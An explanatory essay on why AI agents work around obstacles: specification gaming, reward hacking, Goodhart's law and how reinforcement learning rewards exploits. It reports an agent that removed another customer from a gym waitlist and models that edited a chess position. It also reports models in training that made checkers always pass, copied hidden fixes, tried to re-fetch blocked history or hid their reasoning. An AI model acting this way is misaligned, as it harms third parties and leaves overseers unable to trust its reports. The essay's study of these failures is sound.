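# Why AI models work around obstacles, and why users experience it as deceit

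## Goals, obstacles and workarounds

An AI system can reach its goal by a method that the people who set the goal did not expect or had ruled out. Some of these methods are merely clever, but others break a rule or harm a bystander, and the system may then present the result as though it had used the ordinary method. Researchers knew about this problem long before today's AI models. It has become a public concern as companies have begun to offer systems that make bookings, send emails and write software with little supervision.

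### The gym class

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who found booking his morning workouts a chore. He gave the job to OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model operate websites, calendars, email and other services for its user. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, OpenClaw found a way round the gym's limit on advance booking and booked classes months ahead. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he then asked OpenClaw about moving up.

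The booking software did not properly check whether a customer had the right to cancel a reservation. The AI system used this flaw to remove the person at the head of the list. It then wrote to Andrew that it had "tested" the cancellation, that "it actually went through", and that he was now third. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* recounts that Andrew asked the AI system to put the other customer back. It replied that it could not, apologised, and promised to leave other people's places alone. At Andrew's request, it also wrote to the software provider to explain the flaw.

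The accounts disagree on some details. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, says the early bookings were several weeks beyond the limit, while others say months. Tom's Hardware writes in places that the other customer lost a place in the class, but the messages it quotes mention only the waiting list. The accounts also differ on what Andrew asked for. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asks the system to move him up, while in Information Age's version he asks whether it could. If the second version is right, the system answered his question by doing it, since the only "test" it ran was the cancellation itself.

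The story rests on Andrew's own account, and many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6, made by Anthropic. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that nobody had specified the precise model, and that the latest models from the leading companies would usually refuse to behave this way. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security advice, published a notice about the case (ASD, 2026), describing the removal as something the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. But the notice relies on ABC's report and adds no evidence. The case is best taken as a fairly mild illustration of the behaviour.

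Andrew's surprise is understandable, because a person who asks a receptionist about moving up a waiting list does not expect the receptionist to remove someone else from it, and would not think to forbid it. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* attributes the problem to the unwritten rules around a request, which people assume the software understands. Its writer now adds a line to his requests telling the system to use "only the normal options available to an ordinary user" and to ask before doing anything irreversible, though he accepts that one sentence will not solve the wider problem.

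### Models and agents

The AI model in such a system is usually a language model, a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given passage. It can write an answer, a letter or computer code by doing this repeatedly. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks.

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over several steps. As Tuquero explains, people can set one up by giving a language model instructions and access to tools such as web search. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request and a description of the tools. The model writes out an action, such as a request to a booking website, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then writes its next action based on that result. This repeats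 until the model writes that it has finished or the software stops it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before or between actions, which researchers call a chain of thought. An agent working on a booking task might write that the website has no button for moving up the list, then consider other ways to change the order. This text can help explain why the agent acted as it did, although it may not include everything that influenced the action.

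### Objectives, constraints and proxies

An objective is the goal as someone has stated or scored it. Andrew's objective was a higher place on the waiting list, but he presumably wanted it only by means he would be willing to explain to the gym's staff. The difference consists of constraints, which are limits on how the agent may reach the goal. A constraint can be a stated rule, such as the gym's limit on advance booking; a permission, such as a customer's right to cancel only his own reservation; or an unstated expectation.

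Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that one reason agents "go rogue" is that developers train language models to follow users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect, such as truthfulness or not breaking into systems. On this account, an agent can go rogue without malice or awareness, because the text it is given includes the instruction but omits much of what should limit it.

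An obstacle is anything that blocks the expected route to a goal, whether a constraint, an equipment fault, or a task that can't be done. A workaround is a route around the obstacle. Here, "workaround" implies no blame. For example, a colleague who takes the stairs because the lift is broken has found a workaround.

Objectives also go wrong because of how they are measured. People often cannot score what they care about, so they score a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the number of tests a program passes or the rating a reader gives an answer. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) observes that practical work in autonomous driving, robotics and game-playing relies on such proxies. A proxy works well as long as it rises and falls with the real goal, but a system that optimizes hard for the proxy may find ways to raise the score without better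 meeting the goal.

### Learning from a score

The push comes largely from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model attempts a task, and a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that actions like those in the high-scoring attempts come up more often, and the cycle repeats across many tasks.

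This training procedure responds only to the score. If the grader checks only that a booking exists, then a booking made fairly and a booking made by trickery earn the same reward, and training strengthens both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text on the method, explains that a system optimises the reward its designers implemented, even if they had something else in mind. One of its examples is a language model that learns to give long explanations because the model that scores them associates length with quality, which makes the score a poor proxy for quality. Another is a drone that earns reward for coverage and hovers near users while its battery runs dangerously low, because the reward takes too little account of the battery.

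### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Researchers commonly call this behavior specification gaming or reward hacking, but they disagree on how the two terms relate. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) treats them as related concepts with different origins. It traces specification gaming to Krakovna and colleagues, who compiled a well-known catalogue of cases, and reward hacking to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats them as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* does too, but also lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking.

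*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from specification gaming by when the behaviour happens. It describes reward hacking research as the study of models that learn to exploit a faulty reward during training. The paper itself studies specification gaming in deployment, when a finished model exploits flaws in the task it is given. It adds that such gaming may often arise from reward hacking, but argues that deployed behaviour needs separate study because people ultimately care about how models behave in use.

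It seems most useful to define specification gaming broadly, as any case in which a system meets the literal objective without achieving what the person intended. Reward hacking is then the special case in which the system exploits its training reward or the grader that scores its work. The gym agent was gaming a specification, because Andrew did move up the list, but not in the way he intended. It was not reward hacking, because no grader was scoring it at the time. Its training may still have contributed to what it did, but one episode isn't enough to tell.

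*AI Finds A Way* also draws a distinction that holds despite the paper's looser terms. In some cases the reward is at fault, and the fix is to change what the system is rewarded for. In others the reward is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, and the fix is to close the loophole or enforce a limit that everyone had assumed was in place. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy. The waiting list belongs mostly in the second group, because the request was ordinary and the gym's software lacked a check. Niusha Shafiabady of the Australian Catholic University made much the same point when she told Information Age that the "real risk" was fragile infrastructure. She also called the episode a textbook failure of alignment, meaning the fit between what a system does and what people want from it, which is compatible with her point about infrastructure.

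Many workarounds deliver exactly what the user wanted, so they are not specification gaming. People buy agents partly because agents can find such workarounds.

### One search, two kinds of result

When an action fails, the tool returns an error message, which the model reads before writing its next action. A model that gives up easily will report failure, while a persistent one will keep proposing other routes. Vincent Conitzer, also of Carnegie Mellon, told Tuquero that agents are becoming able to pursue goals more coherently. Tuquero adds that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks, and that in some of those cases the agents looked for ways to cheat.

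The agent usually finds out quickly whether an approach works, because the website confirms the booking or the program runs. It is much harder to tell from the result whether the approach is allowed. The gym's software accepted the cancellation of a stranger's place with no sign that this was wrong. A limit on such actions has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's training, the user's instructions, or a control in the software that blocks them.

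The same persistence can produce admirable work. In the week of the gym story, Axios reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after going through 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the effort said he mostly encouraged the model, for example by telling it to "keep going". Axios argues that the promise and the danger both come from machines that do not stop until they find a way. This is a journalist's interpretation and no experiment supports it, but it fits the way agents operate. A wild idea that fails in mathematics wastes only time, whereas some ways of getting a place on a booking website interfere with other people's reservations.

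Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares such agents to a chess program that beats him, since both pursue an objective. The comparison is helpful in that respect but misleading in another, because an agent on the open internet has no complete list of permitted actions. A chess program can pursue a win ruthlessly without ever playing an illegal move, because its programmers have written in the rules.

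### Permission and disclosure

We can sort most cases by asking whether the agent had permission to use the method it chose and whether it told the user about that method. Either can be true without the other, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a sales summary by nine in the morning, but the sales database does not respond. The agent tries again and then looks for another way. It finds a copy of last night's data in a folder it is allowed to use. It also finds a colleague's password that would let it restart the database, but it is not allowed to use the password. Either route would produce a summary on time.

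| | The agent tells the manager | The agent does not tell the manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted route** | It uses last night's copy and notes at the top that the figures stop at midnight. | It uses last night's copy and presents the figures as current. |
| **Forbidden route** | It restarts the database with the colleague's password and says so. | It restarts the database with the password and writes that the fault cleared by itself. |

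In all four cases, the agent searches in the same way until it picks a route. If it gives the manager last night's copy with a clear note, it has improvised well. Without the note, it has still broken no rule about access, but the manager may act on old figures believing they are new. This is a false report, meaning a statement by a model about its own work that is untrue or leaves out something the user needed to know, whatever the cause. Whether it is also deception depends on how one defines deception.

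Using the password does harm even if the agent admits it, but the admission at least lets someone change the password and ask how the agent got it. If the agent hides what it did, the manager sees a summary delivered on time and has every reason to give the agent the next job on the same terms.

The gym agent took a forbidden route, but by Andrew's account it said at once what it had done and to whom. Much of the coverage still described it as an agent gone rogue. The problem was that it disclosed the route only afterwards, when the user could no longer refuse it and could only try to repair the damage, which the agent had no means of doing.

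Permission is the harder of the two to judge, partly because the user cannot always give it. Andrew could let the agent use his own account, but he could not have authorised the removal of another customer, and only the gym could waive its limit on advance booking. A missing safeguard does not amount to consent either. When nobody has stated a rule and reasonable people would disagree about what the user expected, an agent can ask someone who can answer before it acts. ASD similarly recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where those actions may affect third-party services or other users.

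## How an objective leaves room for unintended solutions

In the gym case, it is hard to tell how much the request, the model's training and the booking software each contributed to the trouble. Older experiments are easier to analyze because their designers defined the objective as a numerical score. We can compare what raised the score with what the designers wanted and what the system did.

### The boat that never finished

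In 2016 OpenAI tested reinforcement learning on computer games, including a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that players with high scores would also finish the race, so they added the game to an internal benchmark for racing games.

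This is a fair assumption for someone who wants to win the race, since the targets lie on the way. The trained system found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

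The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded points. Scoring points and finishing the race went together as long as players followed the course, and nobody had reason to ask what would happen if they didn't. During training, however, the model also tried ways of playing in which the boat never went round the course, and some of these earned more points than racing did.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means giving a learner smaller rewards on the way to the final one. They warn that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless the rewards are "potential-based", which here roughly means rewarding the change in the boat's position. If the boat gained a point for every metre closer to the finish and lost one for every metre further away, a full circle would earn nothing.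 Because the targets reappear, the boat instead earns the same points again on every circuit of the lagoon.

### The brick that ended up upside down

A robotics experiment at DeepMind went wrong in a similar way. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The obvious reward is one point for a finished stack. With that reward alone the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce a stack. The researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for getting the brick at least three centimetres above the table. They reasoned that a brick could only be that high if the arm was holding it.

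While Popov and colleagues were working out these rewards, one version calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. The arm learned to flip the brick over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without any stacking. Popov and colleagues list a fixed reward for passing the three-centimetre mark, so lifting a flipped brick higher would have earned nothing more, although Krakovna and colleagues' summary reads as though the reward grew with height.

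Popov and colleagues saw other failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

All of these were design errors that the researchers could see by watching the arm, and could correct. In their last experiment, they went back to rewarding only the finished stack and solved the learning problem by starting practice attempts at points along a successful movement. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

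### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975, when he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the example of science, where institutions want good scientists but count citations.

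*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, drawn from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them matter most here.

One reason an objective can select the wrong solution is ordinary noise. Suppose a basketball team picks its players by height alone. Height is an imperfect guide to ability, so the tallest candidate will often not be the best player. The team will still probably do better than if it had picked at random, and it can allow for the noise by expecting less of the tallest candidates than their height alone suggests. *Embedded Agency* calls this mechanism "regressional" and says it seems the easiest to beat, although the statistical correction needs assumptions that may fail and may take too much computation.

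The lagoon case is an example of the other mechanism, "extremal", in which hard optimization takes the system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were related. This is harder to foresee, because the change can be sharp and ordinary behaviour gives little warning of it. In a thousand normal races, for example, points and progress would have risen together.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang put the difference into mathematics. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. They then keep only the options with the highest values of M, say the top one percent, and ask whether a higher M still goes with a higher G among those that remain. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur:

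- If both the goal and the error follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the link does weaken as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.
- If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the true goal improves for a while and then stops improving. Further optimization is useless but does no damage. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.
- If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, the link can reverse. Among the top options a higher measure then goes with a worse result, which is the strong form.

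For thick-tailed errors, they derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across all options, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent by the standards of most social science, the limit is about the top half. With 0.99 it is about the top 14 percent, and safely choosing the top one percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. An algorithm that searches through millions of attempts for the best score is likely to be much more selective than that.

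These figures assume that the error is independent of the goal. That will often be false, since a system that neglects its real task may have more opportunity to inflate its score. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when large errors and large goal values are both very rare. They also construct a case with thick-tailed errors in which over-optimization occurs. So a good correlation in ordinary use is weak evidence that a proxy will stay reliable under optimization, unless we also know something about the rare, large errors.

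### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a stricter test that needs no assumptions about errors. It compares policies, where a policy is a rule that determines how a system acts in each situation. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering the true reward. Writing J for the average total reward of a policy, the proxy is hackable when there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

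J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Imagine a cleaning robot scored by its own camera, which counts how little dirt is in view. It has three policies:

| Policy | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 10 | 8 |
| Cover the camera | −1 | 10 |

Cleaning raises both the proxy and the true value compared with idling, so a designer who tried only those two behaviors would be satisfied with the camera. Switching from cleaning to covering the camera, however, raises the proxy from 8 to 10 and lowers the true value from 10 to −1. This one reversal is enough to make the proxy hackable. Covering the camera also scores higher on the proxy than idling, although idling is better.

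The obvious repair is to give no points when the camera is dark. Covering the camera then scores 0, the same as idling. The three policies now pass the test, because the proxy never gives the worse of two policies a higher score and the definition allows ties.

Now suppose the robot can mix policies. If it cleans on 50 days out of 100 and covers the camera on the other 50, its average true value is 4.5 and its average proxy score is 4.0. If it cleans on 48 days and idles on the other 52, the true value is 4.8 and the proxy score is 3.84. The repaired proxy therefore gives a higher score to the robot that covers the camera half the time, even though its true value is lower. The tie was harmless when the robot had to stick to one policy, but it leads to a wrong ranking when the robot can mix them.

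This is the intuition behind the paper's main theorem. A stochastic policy is one that includes chance, and its average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for the situations it visits. Because so many weightings are possible, almost any disagreement between two reward functions produces a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. The best-known form of the result, given in the abstract, is that two reward functions can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The theorem in the body of the paper also allows the case in which both rank all policies identically, so that the "proxy" is really the true reward in other units.

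Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we ignore poor policies on the grounds that good training would not produce them. The same result holds for the set of all policies that score close to the best on the proxy, and for the set of policies whose choices are only slightly random.

But the theorem does not cover every restricted set of policies. For any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point, which gives it eight options. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both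 the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth more. So a proxy can safely leave something out if what is missing matters little enough compared with what remains. The proof does not show whether a particular proxy is safe, or whether a safe one would be useful.

Calling a proxy "hackable" doesn't mean that hacking will happen. The definition covers any pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, however unlikely training is to find them. It even covers policies with a low proxy score and an enormous true value, such as Skalse and colleagues' example of a dishwashing agent that solves climate change along the way. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

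*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition on similar grounds, calling it "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a useful definition should first establish whether the proxy was reasonable, then set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking. This would be closer to how people use the term. The stricter definition is still useful for checking a claim that a proxy is safe to optimize without limit, since one bad pair refutes the claim.

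### Language models

Unlike the robot arm, which started from random movements, a language model starts with a great deal of information about what people want, learned from its training text. It sometimes infers that the purpose of a race is to finish, but language models still find unintended solutions.

In February 2025 Palisade Research, an organization that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported an experiment in which language models had to win against a strong chess engine. The models could also use the computer running the game. Some altered the stored position in their own favour instead of outplaying the engine. Unlike the chess program in Stuart Russell's comparison, these agents could change the board directly, so the rules of chess limited them only if they took "win" to mean "win by the rules".

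Researchers have found most of the recent cases by probing finished models, which outsiders usually can't retrain to see what causes the behaviour. This is why Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, went back to much simpler tests, the AI Safety Gridworlds, which Leike and colleagues published in 2017. Each world is a small grid that an agent moves around. In five of the nine worlds, the designers keep two scores, a visible reward and a hidden score for what they really wanted.

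Çağatan and Zhao turned the grids into text and gave them to four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B Instruct, and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 moves and could see its last four steps. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but nothing about the goal or the rewards. The researchers left these out to avoid prompting the models to recite safe behaviour they might have read about.

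| World | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Absent Supervisor | Qwen3 Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Tomato Watering | Qwen3 Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3 Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3 Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

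In Absent Supervisor, a short path leads through a hazardous square, and the agent loses visible reward for using it only when a supervisor is present. All four models preferred the short path, and each earned a visible reward well above its hidden score. They took the path whether or not the supervisor was there, which looks more like indifference to the supervisor than a cunning choice to misbehave when nobody is looking.

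In Tomato Watering, an agent can make every plant appear watered by tampering with its observations. The gap for GPT-5-mini is consistent with that kind of exploit. Qwen3 Instruct shows no gap, but it performed poorly, scoring 5.01 against an estimated maximum of about 15.

Boat Race is a small version of CoastRunners. The agent earns a reward for crossing arrow squares in the right direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. In one episode, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back off it until the end. Near the end, it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. Qwen3 Thinking went round the track. The hidden score in this environment is higher than the visible reward for all four models, so the evidence of gaming is GPT-5-mini's repeated movement rather than the scores.

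A model can also look safe because it has misunderstood the task. Safe Interruptibility includes a square, marked "I", that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should neither disable it nor steer around it. Qwen3 Thinking did extremely well on the hidden score, but when Çağatan and Zhao read through its moves, they found that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect. It walked straight into the square, was shut down and concluded that the item "must have been picked up". A tester who saw only the table of scores would have thought this the safest of the models, but we can't predict from this result what the model would do if it knew what the square was for.

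These are toy worlds, and the models are no longer among the newest. The missing goal also makes the study weak evidence about disobedience, because nobody had told the agents to do laps or stay off the hazardous square. The study does show that these models can repeat the old failures without training on the particular task. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between the two scores widened.

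### Would more careful wording cure it?

One could object that all of this is just bad specification. On this view, rewarding a target produces behavior that meets the target, so the remedy is to write down what you actually want.

Much of this objection is true. After Popov and colleagues fixed their rewards, their robot learned to stack bricks. Skalse and colleagues, despite their theorem, acknowledge that with some care, people have so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Çağatan and Zhao tested the objection directly. When they told Qwen3 Instruct that its objective in Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

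They point out that this is still less than half the 48.42 that Qwen3 Thinking achieved without any stated goal, and conclude that the prompt is not the main cause of the gap. That seems too strong, because one sentence in the prompt closed more than half the gap between the two models. The rest may reflect how well each model navigates a grid rather than a remaining tendency to collect easy points. The test also covered only one world and one model. The result supports wording as a partial remedy, but we would need more tests to know how much it helps.

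One better reason to doubt that wording is enough is that a complete specification is longer than it looks. For the brick, Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding that its top face must be above its bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. These requirements are easy to list once someone has watched the arm flip the brick over. Some assumptions never occur to the designer. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. A system that optimizes real traffic might similarly depend on the unstated assumption that the routing software has no bugs.

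Telling a system to use only familiar methods could rule out surprises, but people often want them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game, and an instruction to play only as experts do would have excluded it. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and say that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

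The system can also learn the objective from human judgements, since it is often easier to recognize a good result than to define one. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. The learned objective is still a proxy, though, and a system can exploit the mistakes of the people judging it. A simulated hand once did this by only appearing to grasp an object.

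A specification that works today may also fail with a better system. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so the same small error does more damage as the algorithm improves. Our cleaning robot's camera score is adequate if the robot has no arm, but adding an arm makes the score hackable even though the objective is unchanged.

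In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend this argument to extremely capable agents. They agree that most published examples are harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective, but they ask whether this will still work for such agents. In their model, a designer has true preferences about outcomes and conveys some information about those preferences, for example through many choices between pairs of outcomes. The agent turns this information into a proxy, learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest proxy score.

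They compare the outcome with two baselines. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world into whatever scores highest, probably leaving little of what we value. They count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two. They prove that, under their conditions, virtually any fixed objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to a catastrophic result unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information, measured as the minimum number of bits that any message from the designer would have to contain. The danger in their model comes from the agent's competence, and they also prove that limiting its capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

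How much this matters in practice depends on whether real systems resemble the model. The model assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its proxy, which today's agents do not do, and that the objective stays fixed, whereas people often correct an agent as it works. It also covers only objectives that score outcomes, regardless of how the agent produced them. Marklund and colleagues contrast these with objectives that score the actions themselves, such as training a system to imitate people. TechRadar's writer comes closer to this second approach when he adds a sentence to his requests about using only the options open to an ordinary user. Scoring actions gives up the main advantage of scoring outcomes, which is that a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

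So the objection is right about most of the loopholes that people have already found, but much less convincing about those nobody has thought of yet. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must limit the policies available to a system, limit how hard it optimizes, or look for methods that do not optimize a reward. For the cleaning robot, the simplest limit is to mount the camera where the arm can't reach it. This doesn't require changing the objective, but someone still has to notice that the camera was within reach.

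## How training makes workarounds more likely

A camera within the robot's reach becomes a problem when the robot happens to cover it and training rewards the result. Reinforcement learning gives a model many chances to discover such a workaround. For language models, much of this training now consists of programming and other work with tools, where a computer can easily score the result.

### Many attempts and one result

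Developers can build such tasks from real software. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a pipeline that starts with a bug somebody already fixed on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The pipeline separates the fix from its tests and returns the project to its broken state. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. The model then receives a description of the bug and a copy of the project, works through many steps, and earns a reward if the tests pass at the end.

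In outcome-based training, the grader checks only the final result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a flawed checker that cannot distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument. The same thing happens in programming when a model repairs the bug itself in one attempt and, in another, finds a copy of the original fix and pastes it in.

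It is easy to leave a copy of the correct fix where a model can find it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from Xiaomi, explains that preparing a project with the fix in place can leave behind files that reveal it. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, models retrieved fixes from a project's saved history and copied missing functions from leftover folders. The tests passed, so the models earned the reward.

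GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. So how much a passing attempt changes the model depends partly on how many of the other attempts passed.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

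Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks of similar difficulty. In 970 of them it works honestly and succeeds 10 percent of the time. In the other 30 it uses an exploit that passes 90 percent of the time. The exploit accounts for 3 percent of the attempts but about 22 percent of the rewarded ones. The table shows what happens when the honest work gets harder and nothing else changes.

| Honest success rate | Honest passes | Exploit passes | Exploits as a share of rewarded attempts |
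|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 27 | 22% |
| 1% | about 10 | 27 | 74% |
| 0% (impossible task) | 0 | 27 | 100% |

The model tries the exploit equally often in every row. The exploit's share of the rewards rises only because there are fewer honest successes.

Suppose each round of attempts contains exploits in the same proportion as the previous round's rewarded attempts. If honest attempts succeed 10 percent of the time, exploits would grow from 3 percent of attempts to 22 percent, then 71, then 96. The ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows ninefold each round because the exploit's success rate is nine times the honest one. On the harder tasks, the multiplier is ninety.

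Real training moves in smaller steps, and the model usually gets better at honest work along the way. If the honest success rate reached 90 percent, the exploit would have no advantage. Whether a model ends up hacking therefore depends partly on whether it learns the task before it learns the exploit.

Comparing attempts within a group makes hard tasks even more influential. When 124 of 1,000 attempts pass, each pass scores about 2.7 standard deviations above the average. When only the 27 exploits pass, each scores about 6 above it and is reinforced more strongly. But if no attempt in a group passes, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison. On the impossible task, a group of 16 attempts has about a 35 percent chance of including a successful exploit, and a group of 64 has about an 83 percent chance.

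A model learns workarounds quickly from hard tasks and can learn nothing but workarounds from impossible ones. Developers rarely set impossible tasks on purpose, but they do so by accident when the tests require something the instructions don't mention. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that require a typo in the output, and instructions that refer to private discussions the model cannot read. It found that poor-quality tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it often solved. A developer who keeps unsolved tasks because they look challenging may therefore be keeping broken ones.

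Tests can also be too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) calls a task hackable if its tests accept a program that behaves differently from the correct solution. A model can earn the reward on such a task through careless work, without looking for a loophole.

Researchers can deliberately use faulty tasks to train a model to hack. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses an environment of 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. A model can pass by stopping the program before the tests run or by writing the expected answers into the code. For comparison, the researchers train other models in a version without these loopholes.

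### What happens in real training runs

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published examples of reward hacking by reasoning models in training. Rogero (2026) reproduces some of the models' chains of thought in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In one, a model plans to make a checking function "always return true". In another, the model works out that the tests check only whether the program reports success, decides to skip the real work, and writes "Let's hack". When developers penalised such visible reasoning, models could learn to hide it and keep hacking.

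The robot arm that flipped its brick had found, by chance, a movement that scored well. These models, however, wrote down what the grader checked and how to pass those checks without doing the task. The excerpts don't show how often this happened, but they do show that not every hack in training is a misunderstanding of the task.

Later reports describe exploits changing as training went on. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team describes removing the parts of each project's history that would reveal the fix. Later in training, agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download the missing history by other means. Agents need the internet for ordinary jobs such as installing software, so the team blocked particular kinds of request instead of cutting off access altogether. The team then read through the agents' attempts and found that the hacking had effectively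 stopped.

*The Verification Horizon* tests the effect of the reward more directly. The Qwen team trained a model on programming tasks with and without a penalty for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original fix. On average across three benchmarks, passes that involved a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 percent of attempts without the penalty to 0.6 percent with it, while unflagged passes rose from 40 percent to 61 percent. This is good evidence that rewarding the shortcuts helped to sustain them. It is weaker evidence about hacking in general, because the same monitor set the penalty and counted the hacks, so any exploit it missed would count as honest work.

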